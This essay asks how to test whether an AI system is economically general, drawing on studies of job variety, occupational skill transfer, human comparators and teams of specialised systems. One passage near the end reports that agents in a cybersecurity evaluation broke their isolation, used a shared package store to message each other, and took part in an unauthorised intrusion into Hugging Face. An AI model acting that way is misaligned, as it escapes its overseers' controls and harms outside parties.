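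Mintzberg criticised earlier studies, in which managers ticked activities on a printed diary form, because the forms could only show how managers divided their time among activities the researchers had already thought of. As he watched managers work, he instead recorded the purpose of each contact, such as ceremony, strategy or negotiation, and refined the categories afterwards. A tester measuring breadth could do the same, though someone would still have to decide which purposes to merge.

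One long meeting can cover as many subjects as six short ones, though readers often take short activities as a sign of varied work. Of the activities Mintzberg observed, 49% lasted less than nine minutes and only 10% more than an hour. *Mintzberg was Right!*, a replication with four top managers, supported the original findings in all important dimensions. Tengblad (2006), in *Is there a ‘New Managerial Work’?*, found that top executives' time was less fragmented than in Mintzberg's study, but their work had not necessarily become less varied.

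González and Mark (2004), in *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness*, came closer to measuring the variety of the work itself. After half a day of getting acquainted, they shadowed 14 analysts, software developers and managers at an American investment management company for three days each, timing events to the second. They grouped these events into "working spheres", each with its own goal, people and materials. Examples include training new programmers, adding a feature to a compliance program and organising a team trip to a park.

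People worked in about ten spheres a day and stayed in one for an average of eleven and a half minutes before switching. They divided their time unevenly, spending an average of 34 minutes a day on each sphere, with a standard deviation of 51 minutes. The effective number of n tasks is n/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the effective number for ten spheres is about three. This estimate is rough and probably a little low, because the standard deviation also includes differences between people.

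Even three may overstate how many different skills a day required, since two spheres could both consist of writing the same sort of code for different clients. It could also be an underestimate, since a single sphere might involve programming, explaining a delay and negotiating a deadline. The researchers also couldn't match about 16% of events to any sphere. They studied only one company, although González and Mark (2005), in *Managing Currents of Work*, found the same continual switching when they observed 36 information workers at two companies.

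### Different jobs under one title

Jobs with the same title can differ a great deal, so looking up a job's breadth by its title can mislead, although it would be much cheaper than shadowing the people who do the job. *Putting Tasks to the Test* (Autor and Handel, 2013) used a survey of 1,333 American workers to score each one's job on three scales. The abstract scale covered tasks such as reading long documents, using mathematics and solving difficult problems. The routine scale covered short, repetitive work without face-to-face contact, and the manual scale covered physical work.

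Workers' detailed occupations accounted for about 53% of the variation in abstract work, 48% in routine work and 62% in manual work. The rest was variation among workers in the same occupation. These percentages probably overstate the role of occupation, because the sample had only five or six workers per occupation, and workers in such small groups will look alike partly by chance.

People who reported more abstract work than others in their occupation also earned more, by about 7% for each standard deviation. This suggests that the remaining variation in answers reflected real differences, though some of it could come from careless answers. Another possible explanation for the higher pay is that more capable workers both earn more and describe the same job as more demanding.

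A tester can't assume from the label "clerical" that a job is narrow. In the broad clerical group, 43% of workers spent almost all their time on short, repetitive tasks, while 36% spent less than half their time on them. These figures don't show how many different tasks each clerk did, since a clerk could alternate between twenty repetitive ones. O\*NET entries don't show how varied a particular job is either, since they describe whole occupations.

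A job title can also stay the same while the work changes. Garicano and Hubbard report that the share of American lawyers in general practice fell from 44% in 1982 to 29% in 1992. In their census data on 26,151 law offices, 71% of lawyers specialised in a single field. Among smaller, relatively isolated counties, a doubling of local employment was associated with a 9.5 percentage point increase in the share of specialists. A lawyer's job in a small town may therefore be quite different from one in a city.

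But these figures measure specialisation by subject. A divorce lawyer counts as a specialist, yet may interview clients, go through their finances, draft agreements and argue in court, all in one week. Because the lawyer does a wide range of tasks within a narrow range of subjects, anyone measuring breadth needs to specify which kind they mean.

### Where a cut-off would fall

Suppose a test counts a job as varied if its effective number of tasks is at least 3. A specialist knee surgeon's administrator might spend 25% of the day booking operations, 20% writing letters, 20% taking calls from patients, 15% chasing test results, 10% getting insurers' approval and 10% rearranging the surgeon's diary. That gives a score of 5.4, above the cut-off. But all the tasks concern one surgeon and a handful of operations, and if each pair of tasks is only 0.5 apart, the score drops to 1.7. Whether the test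 counts this job as varied therefore depends on whether the distances measure what the administrator does or what the administrator has to know.

A tax preparer's work poses the opposite problem. Suppose tax returns fill every shift for a third of the year, and for the rest of the year the preparer splits each day equally between bookkeeping, payroll and letters from the tax office. A shift scores 1 in the busy season and 3 outside it, while the year as a whole scores 3.9. The preparer therefore falls below the cut-off in March and reaches it in July. The result of a test that samples one day would depend on the date, so the tester has to state the period as well as the cut-off.

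The call agent with the rare, difficult calls scores 1.3 and fails any cut-off that the claims examiner would comfortably pass. One could also count a job as varied if at least 2% of its cases fall outside any routine. The agent would then pass, but so might someone who stamps forms all day and occasionally finds one that makes no sense. The percentage of unusual cases doesn't measure how much those cases demand of the worker, which is what matters.

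Moving the cut-off wouldn't help, because the scale has no natural break. A worker who spends 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of an eight-hour shift on four tasks scores 2.9. If the worker took ten minutes from the main task and split them between the next two, the score would pass 3, but nobody would say that this had turned a narrow job into a general one.

Breadth within a job is therefore a matter of degree, and no single number can separate narrow jobs from general ones. Still, the office manager's shift is more varied than the billing agent's under every distance in the table above, and a tester can rely on a ranking that stays the same under reasonable changes to the task list and the distances. A tester can also rule out a job that scores below 2 under every sensible description and whose few difficult cases go to somebody else, because a system that does such a job has shown very little generality.

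Even a high score reflects only the variety within one job, so an AI that does all ten of the office manager's tasks might still fail in a claims department.

Testers should therefore publish the time shares, the distances and the share of cases outside the routine, rather than combine them into one figure. They should also score the unusual cases separately. If three calls in every hundred are difficult, a random sample of 100 would include only about three difficult ones, far too few to judge a system by. Getting 50 would take nearly 1,700 random calls, so it makes more sense to seek out difficult calls and then weight the results by how often they occur.

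## What a worker does, could do and could learn to do

However narrow the billing clerk's job is, most people would still say that the clerk has general intelligence. That suggests an argument against asking an AI system to do many different jobs:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Almost everyone does only one specialised job at a professional level.
3. So general intelligence doesn't require doing many jobs at a professional level.
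4. An economic AGI test should ask no more of a system than general intelligence requires.
5. So the test shouldn't require a system to do many jobs at a professional level.

Step 4 depends on what the test is for, since someone forecasting employment may want to require more of a system. But even if every step holds, the argument shows only that a system could be general without doing many jobs, not that doing one job is enough. In the same way, someone can be a good cook without knowing how to make sushi, but not if they can make only toast.

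People also credit the clerk with abilities that the calls don't show, because most people can cook dinner, plan a holiday and learn another job. Nobody can assume this about a machine. A strong human chess player can almost certainly order lunch, but a chess engine can't, so the same performance is much better evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a machine.

Suppose two AI systems work on the same line as the clerk. Engineers built one only for billing. The other is a general-purpose language model instructed to discuss only bills.

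| | Billing clerk | Software written for billing | General model confined to billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does now | Billing calls | Billing calls | Billing calls |
| Could do tomorrow | Reception, data entry | Nothing else | Perhaps many office jobs |
| Could learn in six months | Payroll, bookkeeping | Nothing, unless engineers rebuild it | Depends on how it learns |

A tester who only listens to the calls can't tell the three apart. The tester has to give a system other work to find out whether it is narrow or merely has a narrow job.

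### How much skill survives a change of job

All this assumes that the clerk could learn payroll. Economists have some evidence on this, because many people change occupation and their wages show roughly how much of their skill remains useful. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital*, studied West German men using social security records that covered more than 100,000 employees between 1975 and 2001. They combined the records with surveys in which workers reported which of 19 tasks they did, such as repairing, selling, teaching and planning.

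The surveys give each occupation a list of 19 numbers, the shares of its workers who do each task. If qⱼ and rⱼ are the shares who do task j in two occupations, the distance between the occupations is

d = 1 − Σqⱼrⱼ / √(Σqⱼ² × Σrⱼ²)

The distance is 0 if the two occupations have the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Suppose, in an invented example with three tasks, that 90% of billing clerks talk to customers, 60% do calculations and 30% write letters, while the shares for payroll clerks are 30%, 90% and 30%. The distance between the two occupations is then about 0.19. In the German data, the average was 0.24. Paper and pulp processing was only 0.002 from printing and typesetting, and the longest move was between banking and unskilled construction work.

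Gathmann and Schönberg use "task-specific human capital" to mean skill that people can take to similar occupations. A carpenter can use much of it as a cabinet maker but little as a baker. They assume that the share a worker keeps falls in proportion to the distance between the two occupations, so ten years in billing would count for about eight in payroll.

The men moved to similar occupations more often than they would have if they had moved at random, and their moves became shorter as they gained experience. This is because moving further reduces wages more. A university graduate who loses a job after ten years in an occupation can expect to earn 12.3% less after moving to a similar occupation (closer than 90% of the moves people made), but 30.1% less after moving to a distant one (further than 90% of them). *How general is human capital* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010), the published version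 of the study, attributes up to 52% of wage growth to task-specific skill.

These results support the view that the clerk could learn other jobs. Each year, about 19% of the men without a vocational qualification changed occupation, as did 11% of the graduates. Even graduates who make a distant move earn about 70% of their old wage. This percentage doesn't measure their ability in the new job relative to the old one, because wages also depend on education, general experience and how many people want the job. The data also include only moves that people made, so they leave out, for example, bankers who would be bad surgeons and never tried to become one. The study therefore probably overstates how well people would adapt if they were assigned to jobs at random.

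Gathmann and Schönberg measured the distance between occupations. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) estimated how good workers are at tasks that their own jobs may hardly use. They sorted about 19,000 O\*NET task descriptions into 38 groups and used the job histories of 6,033 Americans between 1979 and 2018.

Some researchers infer workers' skills from their wages and choices of occupation. Suppose software engineers write code, while economists write both code and papers. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code, and the part of their pay as an economist that coding skill doesn't explain reflects how well they write. Someone who has only worked as an economist probably doesn't code well enough to have preferred engineering.

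Workers differed most in analysing and optimising systems and in producing technical documents, and differed little in physical labour and in preparing meals. So office workers often find it harder to stand in for each other than labourers do, and office work is what a computer-based test would cover.

Skill at one kind of office work is also a weak predictor of skill at another. In revised estimates, Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, put the correlation between analytical and social skills at 0.10. Under the bell-shaped distribution they assume, a worker in the top half for analytical skills has only about a 53% chance of being in the top half for social skills. Other studies they cite put the correlation between 0.1 and 0.7, but even at 0.7 the chance would be only 75%.

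Freund and Mann's model treats a worker's skills as fixed for life, so it estimates what people can do now but not what they could learn. It also leaves out the cost of changing occupation, so it predicts that only 18% of workers stay in their occupation from one year to the next, when 63% did. They acknowledge that they probably overstate how specialised people's skills are, since some workers stay put because switching is a nuisance.

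### Are people general at all?

Some researchers reject the argument at step 1. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, called human intelligence "quite specialized" in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Later, in December 2025, he said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his example of chess, which he thinks people play badly because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves. He argues, in remarks quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), that people don't notice how narrow they are because they can't imagine the problems that lie beyond them.

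Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, which no person can do. Hassabis holds that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, but he accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

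Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answered in 2026 that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could compute anything in principle, a real person has limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every problem. When energy is limited, a learner that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them than one that tries to learn everything.

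Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new. They prefer this to a checklist of skills because such a list could go on forever.

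Blind spots outside paid work don't affect an economic test. According to Fast Company, critics of LeCun also point out that someone can be a generalist without being the best at everything, especially compared with a calculator. Step 1 therefore holds if "general" means general across human work.

The reply that people have limited time to learn matters more for paid work. A forty-year career has about 80,000 working hours. If each job took 2,000 hours to learn, someone who spent their whole career training could learn 40 jobs but would have no time left to do any of them.

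Both sides make learning central and disagree mainly about whether to call the result general. I think Goldfeder and colleagues choose a better thing to measure, but their goal would make a poor test of whether a system is as general as a person. A clerk would fail it, because no clerk could learn to outperform everyone at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks count as useful. An economic test at least settles that, by counting the tasks that somebody pays for.

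Learning speed is also hard to measure fairly. A system that has read every bookkeeping manual might do the books on its first morning, while one that has never seen a ledger takes two weeks. The first may have known more rather than learned faster. The AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, allows for this by measuring how efficiently a system gains skill given what it already knew and how much experience it had. A tester could also allow for prior knowledge by inventing a company whose products, forms and rules neither system could have read about.

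### Which person the system has to match

"Human level" could mean the level of one person trying every job, of the typical worker in each job, or of the best specialist in each. Consider a test that covers accounts, contracts and software:

| Human comparator | What the system has to match | Could one person pass? |
|---|---|---|
| One person in every job | The same office worker's attempt at all three | Yes |
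| The typical worker in each job | An ordinary accountant, contracts lawyer and programmer | Hardly anyone, and nobody if the test covers all office work |
| The best specialist in each job | The best accountant, contracts lawyer and programmer | No |

Published definitions disagree on which humans AGI should be compared with. *A Definition of AGI* uses a single well-educated adult. The survey by Zhang and colleagues used the median person paid to do each task. Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, which is closer to the abilities of humanity as a whole than to those of any one person.

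Nobody could match the typical worker in every office job, if only because there isn't time to train for them all. Freund and Mann divide work into 93 groups of occupations. If only 40 of those were office work and each took two years to learn, one person would need 80 years. Talent is also an obstacle. If a set of jobs drew on ten unrelated abilities, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten (0.5^10), and most people who do a job are probably better than the median at what it requires. Abilities are somewhat related, so the true figure would be higher, but the weak correlations Freund and Mann found suggest it would still be small.

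The best-specialist standard is harder still. To pass, the world's best accountant would also have to be the world's best programmer, beating people who had spent their whole careers on programming.

A test that no human could pass can still be a good test. An employer thinking of replacing an accountant will compare the system with other accountants, and it won't matter that a billing clerk would do the job badly. The typical worker in each job is therefore the right comparison for finding out which jobs AI could take over. But a system that fails such a test could still be as general as any living person, because passing requires far more breadth than any person has.

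Comparing the system with one person has the opposite problem, because it can set the standard too low. Without training, the clerk would probably draft a worthless contract, and a system could match it with another. The test can avoid both problems by taking the standard of work from the typical worker in each job and the number of jobs from how many one person could learn.

A tester could assign office workers at random to ten unfamiliar jobs, give them three months' training and count how many reached the standard of a typical worker. If 40% did, a system that reached the same standard in four of the ten jobs after comparable training would be about as adaptable as the people in the trial. Ng's proposed test also allows for training, though someone still has to decide what counts as training for a machine.

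### What it means for an AI system to learn a job

An AI system can learn a job in at least three ways. Engineers can retrain it, which means showing it examples of the work and adjusting the numbers inside the model until its answers improve. The employer can give it written instructions, which it consults while the model stays the same. Or the system can keep notes on past cases as it works and look them up when a similar one arrives.

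Retraining a system is the closest equivalent to sending a worker on a course, but engineers may do much of the work by choosing the examples and finding out what went wrong. Retraining can also damage what the system could do before. Goldfeder and colleagues describe "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for a model's capacity and learning one makes it worse at another. A clerk who learns payroll can still answer billing queries. A tester who retrains a system for payroll should check that it can still answer them too, to make sure it hasn't just swapped one narrow job for another.

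Instructions are a much quicker way to learn. A system might read the electricity company's whole handbook before its first call, which few new clerks would do. But a handbook contains only what someone thought to write down. A clerk learns from repeated calls that customers in one district keep receiving each other's bills because two streets have the same name, but the handbook probably won't include this.

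A system with a memory could learn it too. It would have to notice what the three calls had in common, write down the right lesson and find the note when a fourth customer called. A note recording only that three customers had disputed their bills would be useless. Researchers also hope for continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from each new experience as people do.

Senior people at Google DeepMind have said that AI models still lack the ability to keep learning. Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, reports that Hassabis named continual learning as one of the breakthroughs AGI needs. Bouchard writes that people learn at every moment, while models learn only from a new training run every few months. In 2026 Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the company's Gemini models, said that he would probably have called today's models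 AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still can't learn from experience (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

These are informed opinions from people who build the systems, and they deserve some weight because both men would presumably like to announce the opposite. But neither gives a figure for how much a system improves between its first week in a job and its tenth. A system that can't learn as people do might still do fairly well with a good handbook and good notes, and in some jobs that might be all an employer needs.

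A tester could measure the improvement directly by putting a system to work for ten weeks, then giving 100 new cases both to that system and to a fresh copy with the same instructions but no experience. If the fresh copy completed 70 and the experienced one 85, experience would have added 15 completed cases. Without the fresh copy, the tester couldn't rule out that the later cases were easier. New clerks could do the same ten weeks for comparison. They might complete 50 cases in 100 at the start and 90 at the end, which would make them worse than the system at first but better after ten weeks.

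LeCun would mind if a system that can already do forty office jobs from written instructions struggled to pick up a forty-first by experience. The Decoder reports that he quotes a line paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Few employers will mind about the forty-first job, but they have a more practical reason to care about this kind of learning, because jobs change. The electricity company will bring in new tariffs and new software, and its customers will misunderstand their bills in new ways. A one-day test would miss these changes, so the test should run long enough for some of the rules to change.

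The tester also has to decide whether to measure experience in time or in calls handled. A clerk who takes 60 calls a shift handles about 300 in a week. A thousand copies of an AI system working at the same rate and sharing their notes would together handle 300,000 in that week, about as many as the clerk would handle in twenty years. An employer who wants the billing line running by Monday will measure time, but someone who wants to know whether the system learns as well as a person should count calls.

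## One general system or many specialised ones

No one can match the typical worker in every office job, but people collectively do all office work. An accountant, a contracts lawyer and a programmer can together run a business that none of them could run alone. If a company sold a separate AI for every occupation, it could reasonably ask why the collection doesn't count as AGI, since humans also need specialists to get everything done.

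This symmetry argument has three premises: cooperating specialists cover all the work in a human economy, a collection of specialised AI systems could do the same, and what is enough for humans should be enough for machines.

People cover all paid work almost by definition, because a task that nobody can do doesn't become anyone's job. When the work changes, existing workers can become new kinds of specialist. If an electricity company starts leasing heat pumps, for example, it will need people to explain the leases, and some of its billing clerks will learn to do it. A collection of AI products may have no way of adapting like this.

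Equal treatment is also less simple than it sounds. People call the clerk generally intelligent, but hardly anyone says that about the electricity company. If a collection of AI systems did the work of a whole economy, the fair comparison would be with the economy. Someone forecasting employment should count that collection as a success, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues did so by asking what machines could do "collectively". But that wouldn't show that any system in the collection is general in the way the clerk is.

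Whether AI specialists could cover all work by cooperating depends on how much a team can do that its members can't do alone.

### What a team adds to its members

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all at Google DeepMind, study this in *Organizing Intelligence* with a model of a very small economy. Each worker in the model has a capability profile, a list of scores on different skills. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. These profiles are called jagged because they are high on some skills and low on others. Both kinds of worker also score 0.75 for coordination, meaning how well they work with others.

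The economy's product needs both code and writing, so a team's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill, a, and its average writing skill, b:

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing averages 5, but their competence is only 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Raising their coding score to 90 would increase their competence to just under 2. A coder and a writer together average 5 on each skill, so their competence is 5.

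The gain doesn't depend on averaging the two workers' skills, an assumption that may seem odd since in practice the coder would do the coding and the writer the writing. The paper also has a version in which workers divide their time between tasks as efficiently as possible. With the same scores, a lone coder would spend a quarter of the time coding and the rest writing, their weaker skill, and would reach a competence of 1.125, while a pair who each kept to their own skill would reach 4.5.

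Output per worker also depends on the size of the team, m, and its average coordination, c:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the team grows. The last term is the coordination cost, which also limits the size of Becker and Murphy's teams. If c is below 1, output per worker is highest when m = 1.75/(1−c) − 1, which gives a team of six for coders and writers.

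| Team | Competence | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| One coder | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Six coders | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5 | 13.8 |
| Six coders and six writers | 5 | 13.2 |
| Three coders, three writers and a coordinator | 4.4 | 13.0 |

The coordinator in the last row scores only 1 for coding and 1 for writing, but 0.97 for coordination. Working alone, the coordinator would produce about 2.3 units, less than anyone else. Adding the coordinator to the balanced team of six raises the team's total output from about 83 units to 91. A tester who scored everyone separately would rank the coordinator last and miss most of what they contribute.

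The gain from pairing a coder with a writer comes from the assumption that a weak skill holds back everything else, so it isn't evidence about real teams. If competence were an ordinary average, a lone coder would already score 5 and would gain nothing from a writer. The assumption suits a contract that must be right in both law and arithmetic, but not a company that sells translations and tax returns to different customers. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

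### What counts as minimal AGI

The fourteen people in the model are six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Their average competence when working alone is 1.69, and their average coordination is 0.78. The paper calls an AI "minimal AGI" if it at least matches both averages but neither beats the best human at every task nor coordinates so well that bigger teams are always better.

In the main example, the AI scores 1.69 for both coding and writing. Its copies work best in teams of about seven, where each produces about 4.9 units. People in a balanced firm produce 13.8 units each, so an AI that equals the average person working alone still produces far less per worker than a team of people with different strengths. To match that team's output per worker without better coordination, the AI would need to score about 4.7 on both skills.

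All fourteen keep their jobs, but the specialists' wages fall by 30% because companies can run as many copies of the AI as they like, and the extra output lowers prices. A test that measured only job losses would not detect this.

The definition of minimal AGI requires surprisingly little generality. An AI that scored 9 for coding and 1 for writing would have a competence of 1.8, above the human average of 1.69. With average coordination, it would qualify even though it can hardly write, because most people in this economy have equally uneven skills.

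Later in the paper, minimal AGI is defined differently, as an AI whose profile equals the average profile of some possible group of people. An AI that scored 6 on both skills would no longer qualify, because no group of these workers averages more than 5 on both. But an exact imitation of one coder would still qualify, since a group can have one member. Neither definition requires a system to do many different jobs. In a post about the project, Imas explains that the group defined its thresholds by how they transform the economy. That is a reasonable aim, but a tester can't use it to judge how broad a system is.

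### Why more copies don't fill the gaps

A thousand copies of an AI that scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing still average 9 and 1. They can do much more work than one copy, but none of them can write well, whereas a human firm that lacks a good writer can hire one.

Copies of one model share weaknesses because they share the same training. They don't always make the same mistakes, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but on average they succeeded consistently across a whole group only 85.8% of the time. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from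 them.

Running a second copy of a model helps catch occasional slips, but it doesn't help with tasks the model can't do. Suppose an AI misreads 10% of invoices. If its errors are random and independent, two copies will both misread only 1% of them, and comparing their answers will reveal most of the mistakes. If the errors all come from a style of handwriting that the model can't read, both copies will fail on the same 10%.

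This is a good reason to prefer several different systems to copies of one. Systems that learned from different data may have different weaknesses, as people do, so one can succeed where another fails. But this works only if the systems can identify which of them to rely on.

### How well people and AI agents combine

According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news article about the project, the DeepMind group also tested 100 real people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one subject hardly predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

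The scores suggest that people's abilities are uneven, which fits the weak link Freund and Mann found between analytical and social skills. But psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and short tests would make any such link look weaker than it is.

The 32% is harder to interpret because the article doesn't say whether the pairs worked together or the researchers combined scores that people had earned alone. Suppose one person scores 80 in mathematics and 40 in economics, and another the reverse. Taking the better score in each subject gives the pair 80 in both. If they worked together, they might score lower, because the weaker mathematician could talk the stronger one out of the right answer.

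When people work with AI, the team can also do much worse than its members' combined knowledge would suggest. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people made decisions on three tasks with advice from an AI. An ideal team would be right whenever either member was, but the real teams achieved 38%, 36% and 21% of the possible improvement over the better member alone. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

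AI agents have trouble working with each other too. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information in handoffs or didn't check the result properly. Those failure rates don't show that a single agent would have done better, but another 2025 study they cite compared the two and found that adding agents reduced performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Models have improved a great deal since then.

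More recently, Ord (2026) estimated how output grows with the number of agents. Output is treated as proportional to the number of agents raised to some power, which would be 1 if doubling the agents doubled the output. Ord's estimates of that power range from 0.48 to 0.68, which means that ten agents produce about three to five times as much as one. The estimates leave out the time saved when agents work in parallel, which could matter a lot to an employer with a deadline.

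Teams can also do slightly better than a single agent. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), a pair of models, one analysing software problems and directing the other, solved 32 out of 50. A strong agent working alone solved 29. The pair solved four problems the single agent didn't, and the single agent solved one the pair didn't, so the difference could easily be chance.

In July 2026, agents coordinated on a much larger scale without being asked to. Imas and colleagues describe how about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which should have been isolated from each other, found a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. The paper presents this as a breakdown, and it was one, since the agents acted on false beliefs about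 how they were being graded and neglected their assigned work. But the episode also suggests that agents can organise themselves without engineers setting up the means to do it, though not that they would do so reliably on the work an employer wants.

Most of these experiments used general-purpose models in different roles. Products built for separate occupations might cooperate better than these models if they exchanged work in a standard format, or worse if neither could interpret the other's part. A company that claims its collection of products covers all work should therefore test them on jobs that need several at once.

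### Partial answers and whole answers

Suppose a customer asks whether to close a business this year. The answer depends partly on tax and partly on employment law. An AI system specialised in tax and another specialised in employment law may each supply half the answer, but they can help the customer only if they can combine the halves.

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) apply this distinction to people working with AI. Partners can combine partial answers when communication is "superadditive". If it is "additive", they can only pass on complete answers, so a pair solves only the problems that at least one of them could solve alone.

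Suppose every problem has two parts whose difficulties are unrelated. The AI can handle 90% of the first parts and 40% of the second, while a person can handle 10% and 80%. The AI alone solves 36% of problems (0.9 × 0.4), and the person alone solves 8%. Together they solve 72% (0.9 × 0.8) if they can combine partial answers, and 40% if they can't.

The distinction also determines what happens to people's pay when the AI improves. In the model, companies have more than enough AI copies, so a copy costs only what it could produce alone, and a person working with one receives the rest of what the two produce together. The table shows a person's pay, measured in solved problems, if each request for help takes half a unit of the helper's time.

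| | Partners can combine partial answers | Partners can pass on only whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before any improvement | 1.13 | 0.23 |
| AI's strong skill rises from 90% to 100% | 1.33 | 0.26 |
| AI's weak skill rises from 40% to 50% | 0.98 | 0.27 |

If partners can combine partial answers, companies do best by having AI copies attempt the problems and ask people for help. Improving the AI's strong skill raises people's pay because they can finish a larger share of the problems it gets stuck on, but improving its weak skill lowers their pay because the AI stops asking the questions they could have answered.

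If partners can pass on only whole answers, people in this example attempt the problems and ask the AI for help. Both improvements make the AI more useful to them, so both raise their pay. Ide and Talamàs prove that improving the AI's strong skill always raises pay. They also prove that improving its weak skill always lowers pay when partial answers combine, but raises pay when they don't if the AI's lead over people in its strong skill is large enough.

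Both improvements in the table raise the AI's average score from 65% to 70%, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them. One makes the AI a better specialist, while the other makes it more general by filling a gap that people were paid to fill. A test meant to predict who will lose work should report the whole capability profile and whether the AI's human colleagues can finish the work it starts.

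### Jobs the builders did not prepare for

A tester still needs to decide whether a collection of AI systems that cooperates well counts as one general system. The ability to take on a job that its builders did not prepare it for is a better criterion than a shared brand or a single chat window, since a company could put either on any set of products. A fixed set of specialists can't take on such a job, whereas the billing clerk often can with some training.

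One model might read the billing handbook and answer calls on Monday, then read the payroll handbook and prepare payslips on Tuesday, like a worker changing jobs. It meets the criterion if the employer can move it to a third job by giving it the handbook that a new employee would get. But if engineers have to spend three months writing instructions, connecting software and correcting errors before each move, much of the adaptability comes from the engineers.

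A router is a harder case. It is software that reads each request and sends it to one of, say, forty models, each fine-tuned (given extra training) for one occupation. Customers may think they are dealing with one versatile worker. When a request arrives for a forty-first occupation, the router can only send it to whichever model seems closest. That model might still manage the work, because fine-tuning doesn't necessarily erase everything the original model could do. The tester should check how well the system handles the forty-first occupation rather than reject it for being made of separate models.

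Separate products that engineers build by hand for each occupation most clearly fail a test of generality. Such products can be very good. Imas and colleagues cite a comparison in which commercial legal tools answered 80% of research questions correctly and practising lawyers 71%, although the lawyers did better where the work needed judgment about context. An employer who needs legal research needn't care whether the tool could do payroll. But if every new occupation requires another engineering project, the ability to take on new work belongs to the company, including its engineers, rather than to its software.

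An outside tester could apply the criterion by extending the trial of unfamiliar jobs suggested earlier for office workers. The tester would choose twenty jobs, keep them secret until the builders had finished the system, and record any hours the builders spent helping. If the hand-built collection managed none of the jobs, the router four and the single model eleven, the tester could call the single model the most general of the three, even if the hand-built products were better at every job they covered.

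The word "prepare" makes the criterion vague, because language models, like people who have been to school, bring prior knowledge to a new job. It seems fair to allow a general education and exclude practice on the job in question. But a company could train its system on simulations of every occupation in O\*NET, and the tester would then have to invent a job that the system hadn't practised.

Some unfamiliar jobs closely resemble ones the system was built for. A system built to handle billing calls for an electricity company could probably handle them for a water company. A tester should therefore include jobs that differ to varying degrees from the ones the builders prepared for, and give little credit for success at the most similar ones.

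A more serious objection is that a collection of specialised systems could fail the criterion and still replace every office worker. A company could do this by building a good product for each existing job, even if none of the products was general. This is a reason to keep the question of whether a system is general separate from the question of whether it replaces workers. The hours people spend building each product also matter. If a product for a new job takes two years to build, people will do the job in the meantime, but if it takes an afternoon, an employer will barely notice whether the work is done by a general system or by narrow ones that a company builds as needed.

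### General ability without a general system

Building specialised systems could also be automated. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the researcher Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI might consist of many services, each with a limited purpose, instead of one agent that does everything. One of these services would develop new ones, so if a customer needed something that no existing service could do, the collection would build a service that could.

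By the criterion above, Drexler's collection would count as a single general system if it could build the new service without human engineers. No part of it would need to do many kinds of work for customers, but the part that built new services would need to understand a very wide range of jobs. Drexler wrote before large language models became good at so many kinds of work. Companies now rely on general models more than his account might suggest, though they often give them narrow roles.

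Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and the best AI accountant may be one that only does accounting. But the "no free lunch" theorem they cite covers all possible problems, while office jobs have much in common. Billing, law and payroll all involve reading letters, checking sums and noticing when a customer is confused, so a system that learns these skills once can use them in all of them. The models that Kelly and colleagues tested perform very well in mathematics, programming and science, which would be surprising if breadth greatly reduced performance.

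Even if specialised systems outperform general ones, that shows which design is best for a given job, and being the best product doesn't make a narrow system general. The goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose is close to the criterion, because they want systems that can quickly specialise in whatever task comes up.

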